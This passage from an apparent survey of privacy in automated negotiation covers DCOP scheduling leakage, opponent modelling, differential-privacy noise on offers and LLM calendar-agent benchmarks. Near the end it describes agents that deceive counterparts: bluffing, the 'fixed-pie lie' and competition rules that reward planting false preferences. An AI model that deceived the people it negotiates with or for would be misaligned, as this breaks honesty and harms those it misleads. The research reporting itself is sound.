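When messages are simple, researchers can calculate which states an observer should rule out. For long exchanges or ordinary language, they can instead run the protocol many times with known preferences, train an attacker program to predict those preferences from the messages, and test it on new negotiations. The attacker's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 70% of buyers care most about price, an attacker that always predicts "price" is right 70% of the time without using the messages.

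A low score may mean only that the attacker was weak, so the test gives only a lower bound on what a protocol leaks. Differential privacy instead limits what any observer can learn.

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework of possible states to language models by asking the observers what they believe. In the tests, five agents with private calendars of 16 time slots schedule a series of five three-person meetings. After each meeting, the researchers prompt every agent to report how its beliefs about the others' calendars have changed. The leakage score adds up how far these beliefs have moved from 50% towards the truth in each slot. A separate language model that read the messages found more leakage than the agents reported, so the researchers treat the score as a lower bound.

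When all existing commitments were equally disruptive to move, DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked more than GPT-5.4 Mini (leakage scores of 19.2 and 5.4), but its schedules caused less unnecessary disruption. More disclosure did not always go with better schedules, however. When some commitments were more disruptive to move than others, Llama 4 Maverick had both the lowest leakage and the least unnecessary disruption, though the disruption figure excludes the 23% of its meetings that went unscheduled.

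### Central and decentralised scheduling

Much of the experimental evidence on privacy loss comes from distributed constraint optimisation, in which cooperative agents each control some of the decisions and exchange messages to find the best combination. Privacy is a common argument for doing this instead of sending everyone's preferences to one central agent.

Maheswaran and colleagues tested the argument with three agents scheduling two meetings. Each agent's private information was how much it valued keeping each time slot free. If two agents send these values to the third, which works out the schedule, the average privacy loss is 1/3, because each of the three agents could lose its privacy to two others and only two of these six possible losses occur. Both decentralised methods lost more privacy. In OptAPO, where agents begin by sharing their constraints with their neighbours, the loss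 was at least 2/3. In SynchBB, where agents pass running totals up and down a chain, it ranged from about 0.45 to 0.9 depending on the measure.

SynchBB's loss also changed in opposite directions under the two measures as the number of possible values for each slot rose from three to seven. It rose from 0.7 to 0.9 by the count of remaining states but fell from 0.65 to 0.55 by the guessing measure.

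Newer algorithms lost less privacy. Greenstadt, Pearce and colleagues compared four algorithms on seven scheduling problems, each with three or four agents, in *Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms* (2005), an early draft of *Analysis of Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Optimization* (2006). Two of the algorithms, Adopt and DPOP, lost at most about half as much privacy as the central method, according to an entropy measure applied to each time slot. SynchBB again lost the most, often more than the central method, because its agents send cost information in both directions.

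Adopt sends many messages at irregular times, and the irregular timing helped protect privacy because an agent receiving a total could not tell how many other agents' costs it included. Greenstadt and colleagues had expected this pattern of messages to increase privacy loss. In one problem, Adopt's privacy loss was 0.18, compared with 0.33 for the central method, but it rose to 0.28 if agents knew whose costs each message included. Careless programming can reveal how many costs a total includes. If Adopt is implemented with a large constant built into every cost, a recipient can find the number by seeing how many times the constant fits into the total.

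These results assumed an observer that drew only fairly simple inferences. Greenstadt and colleagues also tested DPOP against a brute-force observer, which simulated every possible combination of preferences and kept those that would have produced the messages it received. The calculations took days instead of hours, and DPOP lost its advantage, with a privacy loss similar to the central method's or worse. They could not run the same test on Adopt, because its timing and starting choices vary at random, so Adopt's good result holds only against the simpler observer.

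The experiments therefore do not show that decentralised methods leak less on average. Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2006) conclude in *Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Reasoning* that decentralisation protects privacy better than centralisation only if agents are also uncertain about the constraint graph, the map of which decisions depend on which.

When Greenstadt and colleagues scored each method by how much the best-informed agent learned, the central method had the maximum privacy loss of 1, meaning that one agent learned everything, and every decentralised method had a lower loss. Which method is more private therefore also depends on whether the greater concern is one well-informed observer or several partly informed ones.

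The decentralised methods also spread privacy loss unevenly among the agents. In Adopt and DPOP, the agent at the top of the chain lost no privacy and the one at the bottom lost the most. Arranging the agents in a tree instead of a chain speeds up the search, but it increased privacy loss in DPOP because agents near the top received totals from smaller groups.

### Privacy loss and the quality of the result

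Finding a better agreement can require more disclosure. In *Multi-agent meeting scheduling with preferences*, Franzin, Freuder and colleagues simulated three agents looking for a time and city for a one-hour meeting. Each agent's weekly calendar already had 5 to 40 meetings. The agents took turns making proposals, and the others either rejected a proposal or accepted it and stated a preference between 0 and 1. The quality of a meeting was the lowest of the three preferences. Franzin and colleagues measured privacy loss by counting what the agents could deduce about each other's calendars, and averaged the results over 100 runs for each setting.

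A one-word reply can disclose several facts. An agent that accepts a 2 p.m. meeting in New York shows that it is free then and that it has no 3 p.m. meeting in Los Angeles, since it could not get there in time. A rejection is less specific, because the clash may be with a meeting at the same time or with one too far away. Wallace and Freuder (2005), in *Constraint-based reasoning and privacy/efficiency tradeoffs in multi-agent problem solving*, showed that such deductions can speed up the search while undermining privacy. An agent that makes these deductions proposes fewer impossible times but learns more about the other agents' calendars.

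When Franzin and colleagues' agents stopped at the first meeting everyone could attend, they lost the most privacy if each had about 15 existing meetings. Agents with emptier calendars soon found a time, while those with fuller calendars accepted few proposals and so revealed few free slots. When the agents kept looking for the best meeting, those with the emptiest calendars lost the most privacy because they had many possible meetings to compare. With 25 or more existing meetings, the first acceptable meeting was almost as good as the best and took far fewer proposals to find, so continuing the search disclosed more for very little gain in quality. A later version of the work, *Multi-agent constraint systems with preferences* (2004), also tests strategies that avoid comparing the agents' utilities.

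Franzin and colleagues also let agents reject any meeting below a minimum preference. With 25 existing meetings, raising the minimum reduced both the number of proposals and the privacy loss, but more searches ended without a meeting. Average privacy loss can therefore be low partly because some searches ended early without a meeting.

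## What a sequence of offers gives away

Agents that exchange only offers never state their utilities, but a counterpart can infer their preferences from the offers. Both sides may benefit if this leads them to a better trade.

### Conceding and trading off

After a rejection, an agent can concede by proposing something worth less to itself, or make a trade-off by proposing a different agreement that is worth the same to itself but that the opponent may like better. Faratin and colleagues (2002) worked out a way to choose trade-offs without knowing the opponent's utility function. The agent considers the agreements worth as much to it as its own last offer and picks the one most similar to the opponent's last offer. The opponent would presumably accept its own offer, so a similar one has a reasonable chance of being accepted.

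The algorithm starts from the opponent's offer and improves it for the agent in small steps. At each step it generates random variations, all better for the agent by the same amount, and keeps the one most similar to the opponent's offer. It stops when it reaches an agreement worth as much to the agent as the agent's own last offer.

In one example, a car dealer proposes a green car for £27,000 in ten weeks, and the customer asks for a yellow one for £21,000 immediately. The algorithm might generate three variations in a single step: a yellow car for £28,132 in five weeks, a red one for £26,568 in twelve weeks and a violet one for £28,506 in seven weeks. All three are worth about as much to the dealer as its first offer. The dealer offers the yellow car because it is the most similar to the customer's request. It costs more than the green car, which is a bad trade for a customer who cares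 mainly about price.

The similarity score should therefore give each issue the weight the opponent gives it. The agent does not know these weights, but it can sometimes guess them. *Using Similarity Criteria to Make Negotiation Trade-Offs*, an earlier paper on the method, gives the example of an oil company that can safely assume an ecologist cares more about pollution than about production costs. Faratin and colleagues tested different guesses and found that knowing only the order of the opponent's weights was about as useful as knowing the exact figures. They recommend equal weights for an agent that knows nothing about the opponent's weights, because wrong weights produced the worst offers for the opponent.

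They also ran complete negotiations over four issues with a deadline of 20 rounds. Two agents that made trade-offs until their offers stopped getting closer, and only then conceded a little, reached the highest total utility but needed 19 rounds. When one agent alternated between trade-offs and concessions, the total was 1.27 after 14 rounds. When both alternated, it was 1.18 after 13. If the two sides wanted opposite things on every issue, the highest possible total was 1.6, so the last two pairs reached 79% and 74% of the maximum. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that finding good trades without stating preferences takes more offers.

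### Agreement without any knowledge of the other side

Similar offers do not always lead to an agreement. *Multiagent Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Incomplete Information* (Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2013) proves that a related strategy leads to one under certain conditions, for any number of agents and issues. Each agent begins by offering its favourite agreement. On each later turn, it lowers its target utility and, from the agreements that meet the target, offers the one closest to its opponent's last offer. With more than two agents, it offers the one closest to the average of everyone's latest offers.

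The two-agent case shows why this works. Suppose both agents have conceded far enough to accept some agreement z. If one agent offers x and the other replies with the closest acceptable agreement y, then

|y − z|² ≤ |x − z|² − |y − x|²

where the bars mean distance. Each reply is at least as close to z as the offer it answers, and the wider the gap between offer and reply, the bigger the move towards z. The offers cannot keep making large moves towards z for ever, so the gap between them shrinks to nothing.

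The proof requires that agents keep conceding, at any speed, down to their reservation values if necessary, and that there is a range of agreements everyone would accept. It also requires that an agent who accepts two agreements would accept any mixture of them, which rules out the many-peaked utility functions that Fujita studied. For example, suppose two agents are negotiating over a number between 0 and 1. A accepts anything up to 0.2 or from 0.9 upwards, and B accepts anything from 0.4 upwards. If A offers 0.2, B replies with the closest number it accepts, 0.4, and A does the same by offering 0.2 again. They repeat these offers forever, although both would accept 0.95.

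The proof guarantees an agreement that everyone accepts, but not an efficient one. In simulations, two agents reached 93% of the highest possible Nash product on average, after 72 rounds. If they share the loss equally, each gets about 4% less utility than at the maximum. Nine agents reached 90% after 97 rounds. *Automated Multilateral Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Private Information* (2016), the later version of the work, also relies on simulations to show that the agreements are good.

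Agents also need a reason to keep conceding. Zheng and colleagues have each agent match the smallest concession it has seen from the others, so if one agent stops conceding, the rest may stop too. This happened in a simulation with five agents, which failed to agree although acceptable deals existed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rational agent will keep conceding because it cannot tell whether stopping would prevent a deal. But an agent that expected the others to concede first might still stop. The averages above come from runs in which no agent was allowed to stop.

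### What one counteroffer can reveal

Agents can follow this strategy without knowing anything about each other, but an opponent that knows the strategy can learn a great deal from their offers. Suppose agents A and B from the three-issue example can split each issue. B's weights are 0.2 for price, 0.3 for delivery and 0.5 for warranty. A offers B 30% of price, 40% of delivery and 20% of warranty, which is worth 0.28 to B. B is aiming for 0.47.

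B can reach a utility of 0.47 by the shortest route if it raises each share in proportion to its weight, so it asks for 40%, 55% and 45%. These are increases of 10, 15 and 25 percentage points. A divides each increase by their total of 50 and gets 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which are B's exact weights. A has learned them from one counteroffer, while B's revealed rate is still zero.

This calculation works when each extra share of an issue is worth as much to B as the last. If each extra share is worth less than the last, A learns only how B compares small changes near that offer. A still doesn't learn B's reservation value.

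### Counting what an opponent holds on to

An agent that does not know its opponent's strategy can use a frequency model, which assumes that negotiators first give up what they value least. In a common version, the agent counts how often the opponent asks for each value of an issue, such as each possible delivery date, and assumes the opponent prefers the values it requests most often. The agent also counts how often the opponent leaves each issue unchanged from one offer to the next, and assumes that the issues changed least often matter most to the opponent.

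In the three-issue example, A already knows that B wants to win every issue, so A needs only the second tally. Suppose A starts each issue at one point and adds a point whenever B leaves that issue unchanged. B works down its own list of agreements, as before.

| B's offer | B keeps | Points for price, delivery, warranty | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Everything | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
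| Second | Delivery and warranty | 1, 2, 2 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 |
| Third | Price and warranty | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 |

After three offers, A's estimated weights are in the right order and almost exact. Even the second estimate would have prevented the search loss in the original story. A would have seen that its own proposal to take price and warranty left B with an estimated 0.4, compared with 0.8 under B's offer of price alone, so B was likely to refuse it.

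The close match is partly luck, because B's next offer could be either of two agreements worth 0.5 to it. If B keeps price and delivery and gives up warranty, the estimates become 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43, which are further from B's true weights. An opponent that keeps repeating one offer adds a point to every issue each time, so the estimates drift back towards equal weights.

### Weighing possible preferences

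A Bayesian model starts with a list of preferences the opponent might have and updates the probability of each after every offer. *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) uses this method to learn the weight the opponent gives each issue and how it ranks the issue's possible values. To judge how well an offer fits a set of preferences, the agent needs to know how much the offer should be worth to the opponent. It cannot observe this, so it assumes the opponent starts with offers worth a lot to itself and concedes over time.

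Suppose A knows that B's weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 but not which weight belongs to which issue. A at first considers the six possible assignments equally likely, and expects B's first three offers to be worth 1.0, 0.85 and 0.70 to B. After each offer, A calculates what it would be worth to B under each assignment, takes the gap between that and the expected value, and multiplies the assignment's probability by exp(−gap²/0.02). A then rescales the six results to add up to 1. B's first offer, in which B keeps everything, doesn't change the probabilities because it is worth 1.0 to B under all six assignments.

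The last column shows what happens if A instead expects B to concede quickly, with offers worth 1.0, 0.70 and 0.50.

| Possible weights for price, delivery, warranty | After second offer | After third offer | After third offer, expecting quick concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 (true) | 36% | 71% | 5% |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 36% | 10% | 35% |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 13% | 16% | 1% |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 13% | 4% | 58% |
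| Either order with price at 0.5 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% |

A becomes fairly confident of B's true preferences if it guesses reasonably well how B concedes, but a bad guess leads it to mistake B's firmness on warranty for indifference and almost rule those preferences out. An agent that concedes slowly can make the same offers as one with different preferences, and the offers alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

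*Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2016) surveys these techniques and the ways to measure their success. One way is to compare the estimated preferences with the true ones, and another is to test whether an agent negotiates better with the model than without it. Faratin and colleagues found that the order of the weights was enough to make good trade-offs, so a model can do poorly on the first test and well on the second. The same methods can estimate the remaining preferences of an agent that has disclosed only some of them. Agents that explain their offers in words give an opponent more evidence about their preferences.

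### A competition agent

*ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent that came second for individual utility in the 2022 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 0.001 behind the winner. The agent estimates its opponent's preferences with a frequency model. It also estimates how the opponent concedes and uses that estimate in their next negotiation.

ChargingBoul classifies an opponent by its offers. It splits them into an earlier and a later half and counts the different offers in each. If the later half is more varied, it adds one to an index and repeats the test on that half alone. An index of 5 means that the later half was more varied five times in a row, which narrows the test to the last 1/32 of the negotiation. ChargingBoul assumes that such an opponent concedes only near the deadline. A second index, based on how much the offers are worth to ChargingBoul, separates the remaining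 opponents into those that concede and those that hardly do.

ChargingBoul then matches a late conceder's timing. When 90% of the time has passed, its target utility is about 0.83 by default, but about 0.94 after it has met an opponent with an index of 7. Just before the deadline, it may propose the best offer it has received from such an opponent, but only if the offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by its preference model's estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent. The second condition limits what a stubborn opponent can gain. ChargingBoul also picks its own offers at random from a narrow band of utilities, partly to make its strategy harder to detect.

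The competition results do not show that the opponent modelling helped. ChargingBoul came first with an average utility of 0.742 when the organisers reran the tournament after a bug fix to another agent, but it also came first when the agents ran without their learning mechanisms. Shymanski reports tournament scores but not the accuracy of the estimates. Opponent modelling is still common in the competition, and Ma, Wang and colleagues included it in CARC2025, an agent that negotiates several deals in sequence.

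### Replacing published preferences with inference

In *Qualitative One-to-Many Multi-Issue Negotiation*, Hindriks, Tykhonov and de Weerdt (2010) of Delft University of Technology tested whether inferring preferences from offers could replace full disclosure. They started from an auction in which a buyer publishes its preferences, each seller submits an offer, and the seller whose offer the buyer likes best wins. The winner may then choose any agreement that is at least as good for the buyer as the second-best offer. Each seller does best to submit the agreement the buyer would like most among those that are barely acceptable to the seller. Under most realistic conditions, the result is Pareto-efficient and the deal goes to the seller that can offer the buyer the most.

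They compared this auction with three protocols in which the buyer keeps its preferences private and exchanges offers with each seller separately. In the first, sellers may make only offers worth exactly their reservation value to them, and the winner then negotiates a final deal. This rule exposes the sellers' limits and requires trust or supervision. The other two protocols drop the rule and let the losing seller try again until it gives up. After each round, the buyer announces the winning agreement in one protocol and tells sellers only whether they won in the other.

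The experiments used 50 combinations of a buyer and two sellers, who negotiated over four issues using Bayesian models of each other. All three protocols chose the same seller as the auction every time. The table gives the average difference in utility from the auction.

| Closed protocol | Buyer | Winning seller | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted offers | −0.09% | +0.01% | 2 |
| Winning agreement announced | +0.01% | −0.37% | 3.5 |
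| Only win or loss announced | +1.39% | −1.28% | 11.3 |

Individual runs varied around these averages. Under the first protocol, the difference was below 5% in 78% of the runs, and Hindriks and colleagues traced some of the larger differences to errors in the learned preferences. The learning task was fairly easy because all the true preferences were additive with simple scoring rules.

The buyer never published its preferences, but the protocols worked because the sellers inferred them. Announcing less between rounds did not necessarily protect the buyer. The most secretive protocol needed about three times as many rounds as the second, with twice as many offers in each, and every extra offer gave the agents more evidence about each other. Hindriks and colleagues left for future work the question of how much information the protocols reveal.

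They also replaced one seller with an agent that made random offers above its reservation value. It lost 15 of the 50 sessions it should have won. In the 35 it won, the buyer's utility was 10% lower than in the auction, while the seller's was only 1% higher. The buyer could learn nothing from random offers, so it could not propose good trades.

### The same estimate can help or harm

Once A has estimated B's weights at 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50, B's utility depends on A's aims. If A wants the highest total utility, it takes only price, and B gets 0.8. If A wants as much as possible for itself while leaving B an estimated 0.5, it demands price and delivery, and B gets 0.5.

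B could bluff by asking for price in every offer. It could ask first for everything, then for price and warranty, and then for price and delivery. The frequency model would then estimate B's weights as 0.50 for price, 0.17 for delivery and 0.33 for warranty. If A wanted the highest total, it would take price and delivery, believing that B cared little about delivery. If A wanted the most for itself, it would settle for price alone, believing that this already took away half of B's utility.

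| B's offers | B's utility if A seeks the highest total | B's utility if A leaves B an estimated 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Bluffing | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The total is 1.4 in all four cases, so bluffing changes only how A and B share it. B does better if its offers reveal its preferences when A is cooperative and disguise them when A is greedy, but B may not know which A is. The Delft buyer could more safely let sellers learn its preferences because a seller that used them to demand too much would lose the deal to its rival, whereas B has nobody else to trade with.

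## Adding noise to offers

An agent can add random noise to its offers to keep them from revealing its preferences. In an example from Barkha Rani's *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Alice's agent adds no noise and offers $2,600, $2,850 and then $2,950 for health insurance. Its steps shrink from $250 to $100. If every later step were also 40% of the one before, the offers would level off at about $3,017, which is close to Alice's actual limit of $3,000.

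### Differential privacy for a reservation value

Differential privacy is a guarantee that changing a secret slightly changes the probability of any observable behaviour by at most a stated amount. Researchers developed it for databases, where the slight change is one person's record. Rani applies it to a buyer's budget. Two budgets θ and θ′ count as neighbours if they differ by at most Δ, and for any set S of possible offer sequences the agent must satisfy

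Pr[offers in S, given θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[offers in S, given θ′] + δ

Here ε is the privacy loss, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose δ is zero and a buyer with $5,000 opens above $4,500 in 40% of negotiations. If ε is 0.1, a buyer with a neighbouring budget must do so in 36% to 44% of them. If ε is 4, the range widens to about 1% to 99%.

The guarantee holds against every attacker, even one with unlimited computing power, because no calculation on the offers can extract more information than they contain. But the privacy losses from successive rounds add up. Keeping the loss low also restricts bargaining. If every pair of neighbouring budgets must produce similar offers, a buyer with $5,000 cannot behave very differently from one with $3,000. Either the richer buyer misses deals it could afford, or the poorer one makes offers it cannot afford.

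### Concede, add noise, clip

Rani's agent calculates each offer in three steps. It begins with a concession curve,

oₜ = o₁ + (θ − o₁)(t/T)^α

where o₁ is a starting price, t is the round, T is the last round and α sets how fast the agent concedes. In the last round the curve reaches the whole budget. The agent then adds noise from a bell curve with standard deviation

σₜ = σₘₐₓ(1 − t/T)^β

The noise shrinks as the deadline approaches, at a rate set by β, because late noise could spoil a nearly finished deal. Finally, the agent clips the noisy offer to the feasible range, so an offer above the budget becomes an offer of exactly the budget.

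The experiments used three rounds, a peak noise of 0.25 and a minimum of 0.05, on a scale where 0 to 1 appears to cover budgets from $2,000 to $8,000. On that scale the peak is $1,500 and the minimum $300. For a buyer with a budget of $5,000 and a starting price of $3,500, setting α and β to 1 gives these figures:

| Round | Offer before noise | Standard deviation of noise | Chance that the clipped offer is exactly $5,000 |
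|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | $1,000 | 16% |
| 2 | $4,500 | $500 | 16% |
| 3 | $5,000 | $300 | 50% |

### The test on synthetic negotiations

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations over a single price and trained three attacker programs to predict the buyer's budget from its offers. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05, or $300, of the true budget. Always guessing the middle of the range would be right about 10% of the time.

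Without noise, the attackers were right 82% to 83% of the time. Adding noise cut accuracy to 32.5% for the neural network, and to 38.5% and 40.2% for the two attackers built from decision trees, XGBoost and a random forest. The negotiation success rate dropped from 97.0% to 90.4%, so failures roughly tripled. Negotiations also took about 1.43 times as long.

These three attackers had trained only on offers without noise, so Rani also tested an adaptive neural network that adjusted to the noisy offers. It was right 34.1% of the time. Rani takes the gain of only 1.6 percentage points as a sign that the protection is robust. But the adaptive network did worse than both tree-based attackers, which had not adjusted to the noise. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, since it could copy them. The result is therefore better evidence that the network was weak than that the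 noise protects well.

### The price of noise for the buyer

With noise added, the average price rose from $4,450 to $4,540 on a budget of $5,000, probably because sellers accept offers that the noise has pushed up and refuse those it has pushed down. The paper reports a slight improvement in utility because "Nash surplus" rose from 0.890 to 0.908, but this measure is the agreed price divided by the buyer's budget, so a higher figure means that the buyer paid more.

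The last column below shows the result recalculated as the buyer's average saving, assuming that the price ratios cover completed deals and counting each failed negotiation as a saving of zero.

| Peak noise | Attackers' average accuracy | Price as share of budget | Success rate | Buyer's average saving, as share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 89.0% | 97.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.05 | 68.5% | 88.9% | 93.2% | 10.3% |
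| 0.10 | 56.5% | 90.0% | 91.2% | 9.1% |
| 0.25 | 41.5% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 8.4% |
| 0.50 | 30.0% | 93.2% | 90.5% | 6.2% |
| 1.00 | 26.5% | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.2% |

The noisy rows come from a separate set of runs, so the figures for 0.25 differ slightly from those above. The buyer loses about a fifth of its saving at 0.25 and about three-fifths at the highest setting, where the attackers are still right more than twice as often as they would be by guessing blindly. A buyer would normally hide its budget to avoid paying more, but in these simulations adding noise to hide it raised the price the buyer paid.

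### Reading the budget off the offers

Clipping means that the buyer never offers more than its budget and often offers exactly that amount, so an observer can use the highest offer as an estimate of the budget. In the example with a budget of $5,000, the highest offer equals the budget in 65% of negotiations that last all three rounds, and is within $300 of it in 92%. After two rounds it is within $300 about half the time, which is already better than any of the attackers in the test.

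A seller can also estimate the buyer's budget by rejecting every offer until the last round, when the curve reaches the budget and the noise is smallest. Rani's attackers only observe the negotiation, and the paper leaves attackers that probe for information to future work.

Rani acknowledges the clipping problem and recommends clipping at a public ceiling above the budget instead. But half of the buyer's last-round offers could then exceed its budget. The buyer could reduce this to about 2% by ending its concessions $600 below its budget. It would then usually lose deals with sellers whose limits fell within that $600.

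### What the guarantee is worth

Rani calculates the privacy loss of each round as ε = Δ/σ and sets Δ to 1. The noise σ never exceeds 0.25, so ε is at least 4 in every round. In the last round, σ is at its minimum of 0.05, so ε is 20; with no noise, it would be infinite. The total for the three rounds is therefore at least 28. Rani concedes that the total can be large and relies on the attackers' accuracy as practical evidence.

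Even these figures are too low. The standard formula for bell-curve noise includes a factor of √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), about 4.8 when δ is one in 100,000. Rani prints this factor but leaves it out of the calculation. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) proved that the formula also fails when ε is large, and found many papers that had misused it. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2018) gives an exact method. By that method, noise of 0.25 achieves an ε of 4 only if δ, the "small allowance for exceptions", is about 0.77, which leaves little of the guarantee.

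Setting Δ to 1 is also an extreme requirement, since the noise must then hide whether a buyer has $2,000 or $8,000. Hiding a difference of $300 is more realistic. If the agent did not clip its offers at its budget, an observer who saw only the last offer could tell two budgets $300 apart with about 69% accuracy, compared with 50% by guessing. The noise therefore offers some protection against precise estimates but very little against rough ones.

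The experiment shows that noise can confuse attackers trained on an agent's earlier, noiseless offers, which could help an agent that has just changed its strategy. It does not show that noise protects against an opponent that knows about it. The proof does not establish this for the setup tested either, because it assumes a public ceiling that the experiments did not use.

### Agents that bargain to collect information

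Noise is less useful against an opponent that keeps coming back, because random errors average out. Over nine negotiations with the same budget, averaging would cut a typical error of $300 to $100. The curious agents in *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining*, which negotiate to collect data, have every reason to return. Buron and colleagues leave the offers alone and change the rules to make collecting them less rewarding. They tested three changes:

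- **Matching:** a trusted third party first checks that the reservation prices overlap.
- **A message limit:** the talks fail after 500 messages, and the third party passes on both sides' offers simultaneously so that neither gains by moving last.
- **Enforced trade:** if the talks fail, the buyer pays its declared reservation price, the seller receives its own, and the community keeps the difference.

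Under enforced trade, a buyer that declared $100 and a seller that declared $60 would still exchange the good if they failed to agree. The buyer would pay $100, the seller would get $60 and the community would keep $40. Both would prefer any price in between, so either would lose money by collecting offers and then leaving.

Buron and colleagues simulated 10,000 random pairs for each setting. Besides curious agents, they included ordinary agents, which care only about price, and secretive ones, which count each offer they make as a loss. The table shows how each change affected the agents' average welfare, which includes the value they place on information.

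| Rules | Ordinary agents | Secretive agents | Curious agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Doubled | Went from a loss to a gain of similar size | Fell by a sixth |
| Message limit | Fell by 10% | Loss shrank by 9% | Fell by 10% against ordinary agents, rose by 10% against secretive ones |
| All three | Quadrupled | Went from a loss to a gain three times as large | Fell by a sixth |

The message limit did little by itself because it made more negotiations fail, and a curious agent still learns from a failed negotiation. It also hurt ordinary agents, whose longest negotiations needed up to about 750 messages. Matching helped ordinary agents much more, though part of the improvement may come from leaving pairs with no real chance of agreement out of the average. With all three rules, ordinary agents also conceded faster to avoid the enforced trade.

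These gains depend on honest declarations. Buron and colleagues prove that a curious buyer has no reason to declare too high a reservation price, since it might have to pay that price. But a buyer willing to pay up to $100 could declare $80. It would then match only with sellers willing to take $80 or less, and any trade would guarantee it a profit. Buron and colleagues leave this problem open. Enforced trade also requires both agents to give up the right to walk away.

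### Misleading an opponent model

An agent can also choose its distortions deliberately, using a method from radar research. *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021) considers a radar whose target tries to work out the radar's utility function from its choices. The radar makes slightly worse choices so that its true utility function only just fits the choices the target sees. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) controls the amount of masking with a coefficient η between 0 and 1. If M is the margin by which the true utility function fits the original choices, the altered choices must reduce this margin to at most (1 − η)M.

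The radar loses the most performance when it masks its utility function completely, but how much it loses depends on the function's shape. In one comparison, a quadratic utility function needed changes about a tenth as large as a linear one for the same masking. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts an upper limit on the chance that masking fails when the radar has only noisy information about its adversary, but leaves the case of an adversary that knows about the masking to future work. Rani's experiment also leaves out this case.

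In negotiation, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) made concealment part of the score in 2026. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), two agents exchange offers over several issues and each also estimates the other's utility function. An agent's score is its gain over its no-deal utility, as a share of the largest possible gain, plus part of one extra point. Agent A's part is

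τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B))

where τ(A) measures how closely A's estimate ranks the possible agreements in B's true order. It is 1 for the correct order, about 0.5 for a random one and 0 for the exact reverse. If A's estimate scores 0.9 and B's is no better than random, A gets 0.64 of the point. If A misleads B so badly that B's estimate scores 0.1, A gets 0.90. The rules therefore reward planting false preferences more than merely hiding the true ones.

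The extra point can be worth as much as the best possible deal, so an agent may benefit from accepting a worse agreement if doing so conceals its preferences. In ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), ChangAgent led the season's leaderboard, which covered 25,600 negotiations. But the leaderboard gives only each agent's combined score, so it does not show whether concealment led to better deals.

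A negotiator can gain by claiming false preferences against an honest opponent. Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, in *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), studied the "fixed-pie lie", in which a negotiator pretends to have the same preferences as the other side. Suppose A knows that B's weights are 0.2 for price, 0.3 for delivery and 0.5 for warranty, and claims to have the same ones. A then offers to take price and delivery and leave B warranty. B thinks each side is getting 0.5, but price and delivery are actually worth 0.9 to A. If both had been honest and split delivery to make the result even, each would have got 0.7. The total is 1.4 either way, so the lie moves 0.2 from B to A without reducing the total.

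Gratch and colleagues also tested the fixed-pie lie on 75 people, who imagined dividing a basket of fruit with an opponent. Everyone received the same offer, but the opponent's statements about its preferences varied. When the opponent told the lie, 88% accepted. When it was honest, so that people could see it was keeping the larger share, 58% accepted. The acceptance rate was about the same, 56%, when the opponent asked about people's preferences but disclosed nothing about its own.

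## Disclosing part of one's preferences by choice

An agent can also tell its counterpart some of its preferences and keep the rest private. The aim is to disclose enough for the counterpart to propose a good trade, but not enough for it to work out how far the agent would concede.

### Disclosing some issue weights

Jonker and Robu's *Automated Multi-Attribute Negotiation with Efficient Use of Incomplete Preference Information* (2004) describes agents that can choose to disclose part of their preferences. A buyer and a car dealer make alternating offers over a price and four accessories: a tow bar, air conditioning, speakers and a CD player. Each accessory can be good, fairly good, standard, meagre or absent. Before the first offer, either side may disclose as many of its issue weights as it likes, but the scores it gives to the quality levels stay private.

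An agent first decides how much utility to give up in its next offer. It then concedes more on the issues that matter more to the other side. If w is its own weight on an issue and w′ is the other side's, it calculates a preference difference coefficient:

δ = (w′ − w) / (w′ + w)

The value of δ is 1 if only the other side cares about the issue and −1 if only the agent does. The agent multiplies 1 + δ by a general tolerance between 0 and 0.5, then moves that fraction of the way from its own target on the issue towards the other side's last request. It picks the quality level closest to that point and sets the price so that the whole offer is worth exactly what it planned.

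Suppose the buyer has disclosed that its weight on the tow bar is 0.176. The dealer's weight is 0.029, so δ is 0.714. With a general tolerance of 0.3, the dealer moves 0.3 × 1.714, or 51%, of the way towards the buyer's request. The dealer prefers to fit no tow bar, which it scores at 1, and the buyer wants a good one, which the dealer scores at 0.30. If the dealer's own target is still 1, it aims for a score of about 0.64. A fairly good tow bar scores 0.65, and the dealer's next offer in Jonker and Robu's example includes one.

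### Filling in the undisclosed weights

Since the weights sum to 1, the dealer knows the total of the undisclosed weights. It divides this total using a simple inference from the buyer's offers. An accessory on which the buyer has not lowered its request gets 6 points. An accessory on which the request has dropped by one, two, three or four quality levels gets 4, 3, 1 or 0.5 points respectively, and one with no clear trend gets 2.

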